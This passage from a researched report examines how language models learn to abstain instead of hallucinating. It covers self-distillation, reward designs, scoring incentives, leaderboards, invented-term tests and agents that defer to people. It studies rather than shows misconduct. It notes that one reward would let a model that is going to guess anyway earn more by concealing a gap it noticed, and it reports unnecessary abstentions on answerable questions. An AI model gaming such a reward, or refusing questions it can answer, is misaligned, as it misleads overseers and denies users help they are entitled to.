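Li and Gu repeated this ten times, with new responses each time. The teacher only evaluates the student's text and never writes a response of its own, so the student gets feedback at the points where it begins to go wrong, such as just after it has written that the first price is missing.

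At position *t* in a response, let *p*ₜ(*v*) be the probability that the student gives to the fragment *v*, and *q*ₜ(*v*) the probability that the teacher gives to it. The difference between them is

*D*ₜ = Σ *p*ₜ(*v*) log [*p*ₜ(*v*) / *q*ₜ(*v*)], summed over all fragments *v*.

This quantity is the *reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or reverse KL. For a response of *T* fragments, the loss is

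*L* = (1/*T*) Σ *D*ₜ, summed over all positions *t*,

and training minimizes its average over the student's responses. Dividing by *T* keeps a rambling response from counting for more than a short one.

Suppose that, after noting the missing price, the student continues with "assume" 80% of the time and "cannot" 20% of the time, while the teacher's probabilities are the reverse. The difference at that position is 0.8 × log 4 + 0.2 × log ¼, or about 0.83. If training moves the student to 30% "assume" and 70% "cannot", the difference falls to about 0.03. Because the formula weights each fragment by the student's own probability, the difference is largest when the student often writes something to which the teacher gives a low probability. Training therefore mainly removes bad continuations, such as the invented price in this example.

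The researchers indirectly contribute the knowledge that the problem is unanswerable, by choosing an incomplete problem and writing the instruction. Nobody tells the model this directly or gives it a correct answer.

### Ten updates on a payphone problem

Li and Gu tested three sizes of Qwen3 on 404 unanswerable questions and 340 answerable ones. Some were math word problems similar to the payphone problem. The rest came from AbstentionBench and covered mathematics, history and graduate-level science. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained and the share of answerable questions they got right. Only the models in the "Instruction only" column received the two-sentence instruction during the test.

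| Model and questions | Before training | Instruction only | Trained on 1,120 problems | Trained on the payphone problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, unanswerable | 53.5% | 69.6% | 67.1% | 64.1% |
| 1.7B, answerable | 84.7% | 82.6% | 85.3% | 83.8% |
| 4B, unanswerable | 47.0% | 74.8% | 76.7% | 86.1% |
| 4B, answerable | 90.6% | 90.3% | 90.0% | 87.1% |
| 8B, unanswerable | 47.8% | 78.7% | 79.0% | 85.9% |
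| 8B, answerable | 92.1% | 90.0% | 91.5% | 89.1% |

After training on only the payphone problem, the 4B model correctly abstained on about 158 more questions than before and gave about 12 fewer right answers. Almost all of those lost answers became unnecessary abstentions. Unlike the models in earlier sections that had only learned to abstain more often, this one became much better at abstaining on the right questions. Its rate of correct abstention on the graduate-level science questions nearly tripled to 72.5%.

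The student outdid its teacher, which handled only 74.8% of the unanswerable questions correctly, and the other training runs suggest why. The model trained on the 1,120 problems, which included answerable ones, ended up close to the teacher on both kinds of question. When Li and Gu trained the 4B model on 672 unanswerable problems and no answerable ones, it scored 83.4% on unanswerable questions and 89.1% on answerable ones. A student that sees only incomplete problems is repeatedly pushed toward abstaining and rarely away from it, so it can end up abstaining more often than the teacher. This would also explain why the student's unnecessary abstentions rose from none to 3.2%.

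Those 672 problems worked about as well overall as the single payphone problem, with 86.0% of all test questions handled correctly against 86.6%. One example can therefore be enough, but this small difference doesn't show that one is better than many.

The smallest model gained less from the payphone training. Its score on unanswerable questions rose by 11 points, but the instruction alone raised it by 16. Its overall score reached 80.4% after four updates, then fell to 73.1% by the tenth. Li and Gu attribute the decline to excessive caution, but the final model abstained on only 0.3% of the answerable questions, so most of the decline must have another cause. A developer would need a separate set of test questions to know when to stop training.

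The grading also favors plain abstention over a more helpful reply. For the payphone problem, a user might like to know that the call costs $4 plus 16 times the initial price, but on the math word problems the judge must count a formula containing an unknown as an unsupported answer. Tong and colleagues' reward scheme, by contrast, ranked such conditional answers above abstaining. The $750 reply about physical therapy also counted as a failure, even though the model had stated its assumption.

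### Putting the missing sentence back

To check that the missing price was responsible, Li and Gu restored the sentence that sets it at $0.25 a minute, which makes the problem answerable (16 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.20 = $8). Trained the same way on this version, the 4B model handled 45.8% of the unanswerable questions correctly, slightly fewer than before training. So the domain, the wording and the number of updates had little effect when nothing was missing from the example.

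The loss function explains this result. When a problem is complete, the instruction to abstain if necessary changes the teacher's output little, so the teacher's and student's outputs mostly match and the student has little to learn.

Of two other answerable problems, one about a polynomial raised the score on unanswerable questions only to 50.0%, while one about picking apples raised it to 60.9%. Li and Gu count both as failures, but the apple problem's 14-point gain is substantial. The instruction may slightly change the teacher's reasoning even on complete problems, for instance by making it check whether it has enough information.

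The example doesn't need to involve mathematics. Li and Gu wrote five short questions about unspecified situations, such as which option someone chose under an unstated rule. Training on one of these raised the score on unanswerable questions to an average of 76.7%.

They also looked for a way to choose good examples without labels. They ranked 599 supposedly unanswerable problems by how much the student and teacher disagreed before training. They then trained six models on one problem each, using two from the top of the ranking, two from the middle and two from the bottom. The models trained on top or middle problems scored between 81.7% and 83.9% overall. The two trained on bottom problems scored 68.4% and 66.7%, about the same as with no training.

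The bottom two problems both have answers, although Li and Gu describe them as puzzles so intricate that even the teacher hesitates to call them unanswerable. One is to find the largest angle of a triangle in which one angle is twice the smallest and another is three times the smallest. The angles must be 30, 60 and 90 degrees. The other is about dividing coins equally among eight bags, and its answer is 155 coins. The ranking was therefore more useful than Li and Gu noticed, because it found mislabeled problems. The payphone problem ranked only 541st but gave the best result, so a developer who chose another incomplete problem should probably expect an overall score nearer 82% or 84% than 87%.

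### What the training changed

Li and Gu checked whether the 4B model had learned to detect missing information or to act on it. A judge read only the model's reasoning on the 404 unanswerable questions and decided whether the model had noticed that information was missing. Li and Gu then counted how often the model answered anyway.

| | Before training | After ten updates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning identified the gap | 316 of 404 | 356 of 404 |
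| Model answered anyway | 135 of 316 (42.7%) | 16 of 356 (4.5%) |

About three quarters of the improvement came from cases where the model would have noticed the gap before training but ignored it. The rest came from the 40 additional cases in which it mentioned one. Li and Gu's other evidence suggests that these extra mentions did not come from better detection. They trained probes on the original model's internal activity to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.957 on the original model and 0.955 on the trained one. The information was already there before training, which probably just made the model more likely to mention it.

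This also helps explain how a single example could affect answers about history and physics. One word problem can strengthen the link between a model's existing ability to recognize gaps and a response it already knows how to give, even though it can't teach the model to recognize gaps in every subject. Li and Gu found that the payphone problem pushed the weights in a direction similar to that of a batch of other unanswerable problems. The similarity was 0.81, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. For the complete version of the payphone problem it was 0.52, and for training on solutions to ordinary problems it was only 0.05, which fits with the small loss of accuracy on answerable questions.

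The result agrees with research on the commit-abstain circuit, in which a signal to abstain often arrives too late or too weakly to stop an answer. By contrast, training on questions about time, where models had to learn a more specialized kind of check, transferred poorly.

However, the test questions cover many subjects but only one type of gap. Many of the unanswerable questions are the ends of longer problems and look incomplete. One is "What is its oscillation frequency?", with no mention of what "it" is. The payphone problem begins by referring to "that price" when no price has been mentioned. The question about the dog's medicine has no such sign, and that kind of gap might be harder for a model to detect.

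### Rewarding a model for stopping

Two months before Li and Gu's paper, Tsvilodub and colleagues had tried to fix the same failure with reinforcement learning. If models notice a gap early and then talk themselves into an answer, training could reward them for stopping once they have noticed it. The reward for each response is

*r* = 0.5 + 0.5 × *accuracy* − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*.

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. A language model checks each of the *n* sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first one it flags as mentioning missing information. If it flags none, the last term is zero.

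A model that notices a gap at sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and correctly abstains earns 1 − 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.625. If it stops at sentence 12, it earns about 0.92. If it continues to sentence 40 and invents an answer, it earns 0.125.

The formula gives 0.5 to a model that invents an answer without ever mentioning the gap, so a model that is going to guess anyway earns more by not mentioning it. A model could also earn more by mentioning the gap later, but Tsvilodub and colleagues found no sign of such delays. The trained models mentioned missing information at about the same point as before training, or earlier, and wrote less afterward.

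The researchers trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion on data in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. In the main results, abstention recall rose by 17.5 points on average, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. The reasoning became 44% shorter. A simpler reward that penalized all long reasoning shortened it even more but lowered accuracy by 9 points.

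The part of the reward that encourages stopping probably wasn't what improved abstention. A third reward depended only on accuracy, with correct abstentions counting as correct, and it also raised recall. On the AbstentionBench questions it did so more than the full formula, although it lost more accuracy on the answerable ones:

| Three 4B models, AbstentionBench questions | Before training | Accuracy only | With reward for stopping |
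|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, subjective questions and false premises | 46% | 73% | 61% |
| Recall, other unanswerable questions | 69% | 85% | 77% |
| Accuracy, subjective questions and false premises | 64% | 56% | 66% |
| Accuracy, other answerable questions | 72% | 69% | 72% |

These rewards all give credit for a correct abstention, which ordinary reasoning training never does. That supports the view that the missing credit caused much of the problem. The reward term for stopping seems to save computing time and protect right answers, but also to reduce correct abstentions.

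More elaborate ways of rewarding abstention may not add much. Pan and colleagues adjusted the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of each question. Their method has the model attempt a question eight times and adds 1 − 2*p* to the training score of each abstention, where *p* is the share of its definite answers that are right. Abstaining therefore gains 0.5 if one of four definite answers is right and loses 0.5 if three are. Compared with fixed rewards of 1 for right answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers, this gave Llama 3.1 8B a better balance of correct and unnecessary abstentions on only 17 of 31 sets of questions, with a single training run for each method.

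Li and Gu's method needs no labels and only ten updates, much less than any of these methods require. But the results aren't directly comparable. Tsvilodub and colleagues warned their models about missing information in every test, before and after training, so their gains are beyond what the warning alone achieved. Their tests also included false premises and matters of opinion, which Li and Gu's did not.

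### When the gap is in the model

Any careful reader can see that the payphone problem leaves out a price. When a model can't answer a question about an obscure person's birthday, the missing fact is absent from its memory, not from the question, and the model may have no sign of that. None of Li and Gu's unanswerable test questions was of this second kind, and there are good reasons to doubt that their method would work as well on such questions.

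The teacher is the same model with an extra instruction to abstain when necessary, so it has the same false beliefs. The instruction is of little help when the model has no indication that it should abstain. Suppose the student is 90% sure, wrongly, that a botanist was born in Leipzig. If the teacher is also 90% sure, their probabilities match, the loss is zero and the student learns nothing. The same would happen with the Karpathy question, where features for a familiar name switched off Claude's default of abstaining.

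Models carry some information about what they don't know, such as features that respond to unfamiliar names. If an instruction can get a model to act on that information, training might make the behavior permanent. For example, a model that abstains on questions about invented athletes only when told to be careful might learn to abstain without being told. Li and Gu's experiments did not test this.

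For errors that neither the student nor the teacher suspects, Li and Gu suggest using a stronger model as the teacher or checking answers against retrieved documents. But a stronger teacher that knows where the botanist was born will push the student toward naming the right town rather than saying "I don't know". The student would then learn to state a fact it doesn't know, which is how unfamiliar finetuning examples teach a model to guess.

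## Scoring rules and the defaults of released models

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives no credit for abstaining, and neither do most of the tests that developers use to compare finished models. Adam Kalai and three colleagues, most of them from OpenAI, argue that this is why hallucination persists even though researchers know many ways to reduce it. They first published the argument in 2025 and gave a fuller version in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026). In the later paper, they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained.

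### Why pretraining leaves errors behind

The first half of the argument compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a pile of statements, half from the training text, which we assume contains no errors, and half chosen at random from all plausible errors. A language model can sort this pile if we accept every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

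share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × (share of the pile it sorts wrongly) − *V*/*E* − δ.

*V* is the number of valid statements, which is usually far smaller than *E*. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the training text above the cutoff and the share of the model's own output above it. Pretraining tends to make δ small, and a model with a small δ is *calibrated* in this limited sense.

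The factor of 2 holds for both kinds of sorting mistake. If the model accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2*E*) of the pile, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/*E*, more than twice its share of the pile. The other mistake is to reject valid statements. Suppose the rejected ones make up 10% of the training text, and therefore 5% of the pile. A calibrated model also puts about 10% of its output below the cutoff. There are few valid statements, and each one below the cutoff has a probability of at most 1/*E*, so they can account for very little of that output, and nearly all of it must be errors.

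Spelling follows patterns, so a model is good at telling correct spellings from errors and rarely misspells words. But if the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the model can't tell the correct date from the 364 false ones.

To estimate how often such birthdays come up, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's log belong to species that appear only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Likewise, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once is an estimate of how often a fact the model has never seen will come up. A calibrated model states birthdays about as often as its training text does, so it also states them for unfamiliar people, and those birthdays are almost always wrong.

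The full bound for such facts is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *s* is the share of training examples with a fact seen only once, *E* is now the number of wrong answers to each question, and *N* is the number of training examples. With *s* at 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, a billion examples give a minimum error rate of about 19%. A million examples give only about 8%. The simpler rule from the first section, that the error rate is at least *s*, is therefore a good approximation only for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between facts seen once, calibration and hallucination.

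Not every error involves a fact that appeared only once in the training data. Titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, but models are notorious for inventing references. Models also miscount letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts, probably because models process text in fragments rather than letter by letter.

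*Innovation* (2026) objects to the definition of a fact in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theory. It points out that the definition depends only on the source of the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement were correct. The *Nature* version is less open to this objection because it starts with a separate set of errors and assumes only that the training text contains none of them.

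The earlier paper's title makes its conclusion sound bleaker than it is. Hallucination is unavoidable only for a model that stays calibrated, and finetuning can make a model say "I don't know" much more often than the phrase appears in the training text. In a summary on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues call it a misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The theory explains why pretrained models guess, but not why finetuned models still do.

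### How accuracy scoring rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues attribute models' guessing to the way people score them. If a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing, a guess can only help. They reviewed ten widely used evaluations from four leaderboards and found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, an "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points out of 10 because it doesn't help the user, while a "fair" reply containing hallucinations could earn 5 or 6.

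One illustration of the effect uses two small OpenAI models from 2025 and SimpleQA, a collection of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered the questions twice, first with no added instructions and then with a note that only correct answers would earn credit, so it should guess if unsure.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
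| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. It had ranked lower in the first comparison because abstentions counted against it.

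The figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini was good at choosing when to abstain. When instructed to guess, it answered an additional 62% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 6 points. If its other answers stayed about the same, fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. The small open models in Moon's experiment did not show this ability.

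### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers on existing tests and telling the model the size of the penalty. They call this an *open rubric*. Under the answering rule in the first section, with one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, a model should answer only if it is at least 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% confident when the penalty is 0, 1, 3 or 9 points, respectively. A good model would abstain more as the stated penalty rises and make its best guess when the penalty is zero.

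They tested how such scoring would affect a developer's decision to adopt a simple safeguard. A model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't. The table shows the results on SimpleQA with no penalty stated. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores, so they could be off by a point.

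| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. If a wrong answer loses one point, the check raises the scores of all four models, whether or not the question mentions the penalty.

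Stating the penalty in the question did change the models' behavior. Without the check, it raised GPT-5's average score under a one-point penalty from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models remained overconfident. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Kalai and colleagues report that the check improves scores under open rubrics at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, they used a different check. When its two answers disagreed, the model picked the better one instead of abstaining. That result shows that a second attempt can improve a guess, but it doesn't make abstention compatible with accuracy scoring.

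The paper makes a strong case that accuracy scoring gives developers a reason to prefer models that guess, but it doesn't measure how often they act on that reason. Some evidently don't, or not fully, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though abstaining lowered its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 likewise left about a third of the questions unanswered when it was given no other instructions, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was instructed to guess.

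Testing a model with open rubrics doesn't show what it does by default. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. A model could adjust perfectly to stated penalties and still guess whenever nobody mentions one. To test the default, a tester has to leave the penalty out and decide separately how much a wrong answer matters.

### Two scores for the same answers

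The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a leaderboard that penalizes wrong answers. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including business, law and health. A language model had written them from academic and industry sources. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. It reports two main measures besides accuracy:

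net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The net score reflects both knowledge and restraint. The hallucination rate is the number of questions a model answered wrongly, as a share of all those it answered wrongly, answered partially or declined to answer.

In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. Subtracting Fable's net score from its accuracy shows that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It failed to get 21% right, so its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

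Fable's leaderboard entries carry the label "Default Fallback". Artificial Analysis doesn't explain the phrase beside the scores or connect it with abstention there, so the label doesn't show that Anthropic installed a fallback in this report's sense.

Carbon's accuracy must have been between 45% and about 65%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The upper limit follows from the net scores, because versions of Fable have the three highest, the lowest of which is 64. The table compares the two models with Gemini 3 Pro, which was tested on the original version of the test a year earlier. All figures except the published scores are calculations.

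| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (original test) | about 54% | about 41% | about 5% | about 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45% to 65% | about 2% | 33% to 53% | 4% | 43 to 64 |

Fable had a hallucination rate of 57%, but only about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong, because it answered so many questions correctly. Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4%, and between 2% and 5% of its answers were wrong. Carbon was more reliable when it answered, but it left a third to a half of the questions without a full answer.

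Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, and Fable scores higher on it. If the deduction were *L* points, Fable would score about 79 − 12*L*. If Carbon's accuracy were 45%, it would score 45 − 2.3*L* and overtake Fable once *L* passed 3.5. If its accuracy were 65%, it would overtake Fable once *L* passed about 1.3. Someone looking for ideas to check later would probably prefer Fable, while a lawyer who needs a citation might well prefer Carbon. By June 2026, according to Voss, a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, and one court had ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000.

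A model that gets very few questions right can also have a low hallucination rate. The next lowest rate after the two Gemini models was 8%, from LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough for a phone. Suppose such a model gets 5% of the questions right. If it hallucinates on 8% of the remaining 95%, it answers 7.6% of all the questions wrongly. It abstains on about 87% of the questions, but 60% of the answers it does give are wrong, and its net score is below zero.

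Deciding when to abstain may even be easier for a model with little knowledge. A model that knows nothing about Icelandic law can decline every question about it, while a model that has learned half of it has to work out which questions it can answer. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that only larger models are intelligent enough to avoid hallucination. But a low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model of any size is good at recognizing what it doesn't know.

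### From 88% to 4%

Google's models have changed more than any others for which these figures are available. In November 2025, Aigazine reported hallucination rates of about 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and versions of Gemini 2.5. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro still had the best net score of the 40 models then on the leaderboard, 13 points, mainly because of its accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, had a hallucination rate of 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, from autumn 2026, brought the rate down to 4%.

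The order of those last two is uncertain. At Carbon's launch, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported a higher hallucination rate for Carbon than for Argon. The current leaderboard puts Carbon slightly ahead, but Carbon's figure is for medium reasoning effort and Argon's is for high.

The questions changed, so the old and new tests aren't exactly comparable, but that can hardly explain a drop of more than 80 points. Greater knowledge can't explain it either. If Carbon had responded to gaps in its knowledge as Gemini 3 Pro did, it would have answered about 31% of the questions wrongly even with 65% accuracy (88% of the remaining 35%). Instead it answered about 2% wrongly. Google must have changed something that affects how Gemini responds when it lacks an answer.

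The scores don't show what caused this result or whether Google intended it. It could have come from finetuning on "I don't know" labels, a reward that penalized wrong answers, or a general effort to make the model more cautious. According to Franzen, Google hadn't published a technical report on Carbon when it announced the model.

Developers' public statements give some idea of what they want. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks giving no answer below a right answer and above a wrong one but, as Kalai and colleagues note, doesn't specify by how much. OpenAI also rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't do impossible tasks. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a net score that subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Its interpretability researchers attribute Claude's default of abstaining to finetuning.

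Google has put more emphasis on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite its Gemini 3 announcement as an example of presenting SimpleQA accuracy as a headline result, although SimpleQA's creators intended it to be used differently. According to Werth's *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns*, Google declined in 2026 to say how often Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucinates.

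However, developers may not train their models on the preferences they state or the metrics they publish. To work out which default a reward scheme favors, we would need to know its rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and which questions it was applied to. OpenAI's ranking is compatible with a tiny penalty for wrong answers, which would favor guessing, and with a huge one, which would favor abstaining on almost every question.

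Fable's 57% also doesn't show that Anthropic chose to let it guess. The questions that a very knowledgeable model still gets wrong may be those on which it has learned something false, and it would have little reason to doubt those answers. Fable's rate could therefore be high even if Anthropic had trained it hard to abstain. Argon's and Carbon's low rates are better evidence of a change in policy, because the numbers don't fit the alternative explanation that these models knew the answers.

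Commercial models differ in size, pretraining data, finetuning and reasoning effort all at once. In the Llama 2 experiments, Kang and colleagues changed only the target answers or the rewards, so they could attribute the new default to that change. A developer could settle the question for a commercial model by publishing results for two copies that differed only in their abstention training.

### Terms that do not exist

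The AA-Omniscience questions have known answers, so a model that abstains may miss a point it could have earned. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) instead tests models on things that don't exist, where any substantive answer is a hallucination. Jung and Gonen invented 62,411 concepts by recombining parts of real ones. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then substituted it for "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". They made up names of events and works similarly, such as a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". Then they discarded every candidate that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

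Jung and Gonen asked 23 language models whether each concept exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply abstained. They tested six core models, all open and with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on the complete set. These six hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether a concept exists and 33.4% of the time when asked what it means.

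Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to invent information when the question presupposes that the thing exists. That fits the blind-guess account, because finetuning data probably contains many questions about what a term means and few in which the term means nothing, whereas a question about whether something exists can be answered yes or no.

But a model could score perfectly on the existence questions by answering "no" every time, so the lower figure doesn't show that the models recognized half of the invented terms they went on to define. A better test would mix real and invented terms and check whether the model says "yes" to the real ones.

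The models' defaults also differ widely, which the averages don't show. Across all the questions, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 7.3% of cases, Qwen 2.5 7B in 9.1%, Mistral 7B in 33.9% and Gemma 3 12B in 73.3%. One model can also have different defaults for different kinds of question. In a smaller test on invented technical terms, Llama supplied a meaning for 26.4% but a date of origin for fewer than 1%. Gemma supplied a meaning for 87.3% and, when users asked directly whether the terms existed, said that a third of them did.

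Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, the models that abstained most on Jung and Gonen's invented concepts, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Part of their advantage therefore comes from general caution, but not all of it, because most models still abstained much more often on invented concepts than on common ones.

This is an easy test of selectivity because each common concept appeared at least 500 times in the document collection. Telling an invented term from a real but rare one is harder. Jung and Gonen compared the models' abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept. The rates for invented concepts correlated strongly with those for rare ones (0.78, where 1 is the maximum) and only weakly with those for common ones (0.31). They present this as a benefit because invented concepts can stand in for rare ones in tests. It also means that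 a developer who trains a model to reject invented terms may make it reject rare diseases and obscure laws as well.

Neither larger size nor specialist training reliably reduced hallucination. Among the Qwen 3 models, hallucination mostly fell as size increased to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 supplied a meaning for 50.9% of the invented technical terms, almost twice as many as Llama 3.1 8B. On invented medical terms, finetuning on medical material nearly halved one small Gemma model's hallucination rate, from 90.1% to 47.2%, but a medical version of Mistral 7B did worse than the original (76.0% against 66.8%). A legal version of Mistral 7B did much worse than the original on invented legal terms (89.7% against 63.8%).

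Averaged over the four basic questions and both types of concept in Jung and Gonen's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash hallucinated in about 23% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 21%. All three rates are far below the 88% that Aigazine reported for versions of Gemini 2.5 on real facts, which is consistent with the idea that models detect a strange name more easily than a missing fact about a familiar subject. Jung and Gonen tested neither of the Gemini 4 models, so their results can't show whether the drop to 4% in the other test carries over to invented terms.

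Some abstentions also contained false statements, so a developer who counted only abstentions would have recorded those replies as successes. Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies that their judge had counted as abstentions and found false information in 11. For example, when they asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" took place, Qwen 3 8B replied that there appeared to be no well-known event of that name, but then described a Delta flight that a train derailment had supposedly grounded in Atlanta in 2017.

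Commercial chatbots often search the web before answering. Jung and Gonen noticed that searching helped the chatbots abstain, probably because a search for an invented term finds nothing. A search for a rare real term may return a few loosely related pages, which make a wrong answer more likely. Hospitals and security agencies may forbid searches to protect their data, although a confidently invented answer could be especially harmful there.

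## Agents that defer to another model or ask a person

A chatbot can say "I don't know" and leave the user no worse off. An *agent*, a model that uses tools to do things like run code, edit files or send messages, may take hundreds of steps to finish a job. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database and finds, halfway through, two different addresses for the same customer. If it stops, half the records are in each system, but if it continues, it has to guess which address is right. It could ask the person who assigned the job, but that person may be in a meeting and already have questions from five other agents to answer.

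The agent can't avoid the problem by asking all its questions at the start. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed facts that agents needed for programming and database tasks, or made them vague. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of these gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% with only the written request. Most of the gaps became apparent only after the work had begun, so an agent's trigger for asking has to keep working throughout the job.

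### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced *learning to defer* in 2018, in *Predict Responsibly*. They trained a classifier together with a rule for passing some cases to an outside decision-maker, such as a doctor. The training minimizes the mistakes of the whole system:

total loss = model's errors on the cases it keeps + expert's errors on the cases it passes on + any charge for deferring.

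When a model should defer therefore depends on the expert as well as the model. A classifier that is 70% sure should defer to an expert who gets 90% of such cases right, but not to one who gets 60% right. Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also lets the classifier concentrate on the cases that the expert handles badly.

The number of errors changes in jumps, so it is hard to minimize through the small adjustments used in training. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag found a smooth substitute that leads to the best rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Both methods decide only once per case whether to hand it over, either before or after the model has done its work, but an agent may need to hand over a task partway through.

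### Handing over in the middle of an answer

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) proposes a rule for when a small model should hand a question to a larger one. The small model starts on the question, and after each step the system updates its estimate *B* of the chance that the small model will succeed. If *B* falls too low, the larger model takes over. Shaikh calls this "self-escalation", although no person is involved.

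Let *q* be the larger model's chance of success, *L* the cost of a wrong answer, γ the cost of handing over, κ the cost of each further step by the small model, and *n* the number of steps it has left. Finishing the answer costs *n*κ + (1 − *B*)*L* on average, and handing over costs γ + (1 − *q*)*L*. Handing over is cheaper when

*B* < *q* − γ/*L* + *n*κ/*L*.

The rule for handing over is the answering rule from the first section, with the larger model's answer in place of an abstention. With *q* = 0.90, *L* = 1 and γ = 0.15, the small model should hand over at its last step if its chance of success is below 0.90 − 0.15 = 75%. If each step carries a penalty of 0.002 and 39 steps remain, the threshold is 0.75 + 39 × 0.002 = 82.8%.

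The system updates its estimate of the chance of success using Bayes' rule. Each step produces a signal, such as how unsure the model was about its next word fragment, and the system multiplies the odds of success by how much more common that signal is in successful answers than in failed ones. In Shaikh's simulation, the signal *e* is a number between 0 and 1, and the multiplier is ((1 − *e*)/*e*)². The small model starts with a 60% chance of success, or odds of 1.5. A signal of 0.6 multiplies the odds by 0.44 and lowers the chance to 40%. A signal of 0.3 would instead raise it to 89%.

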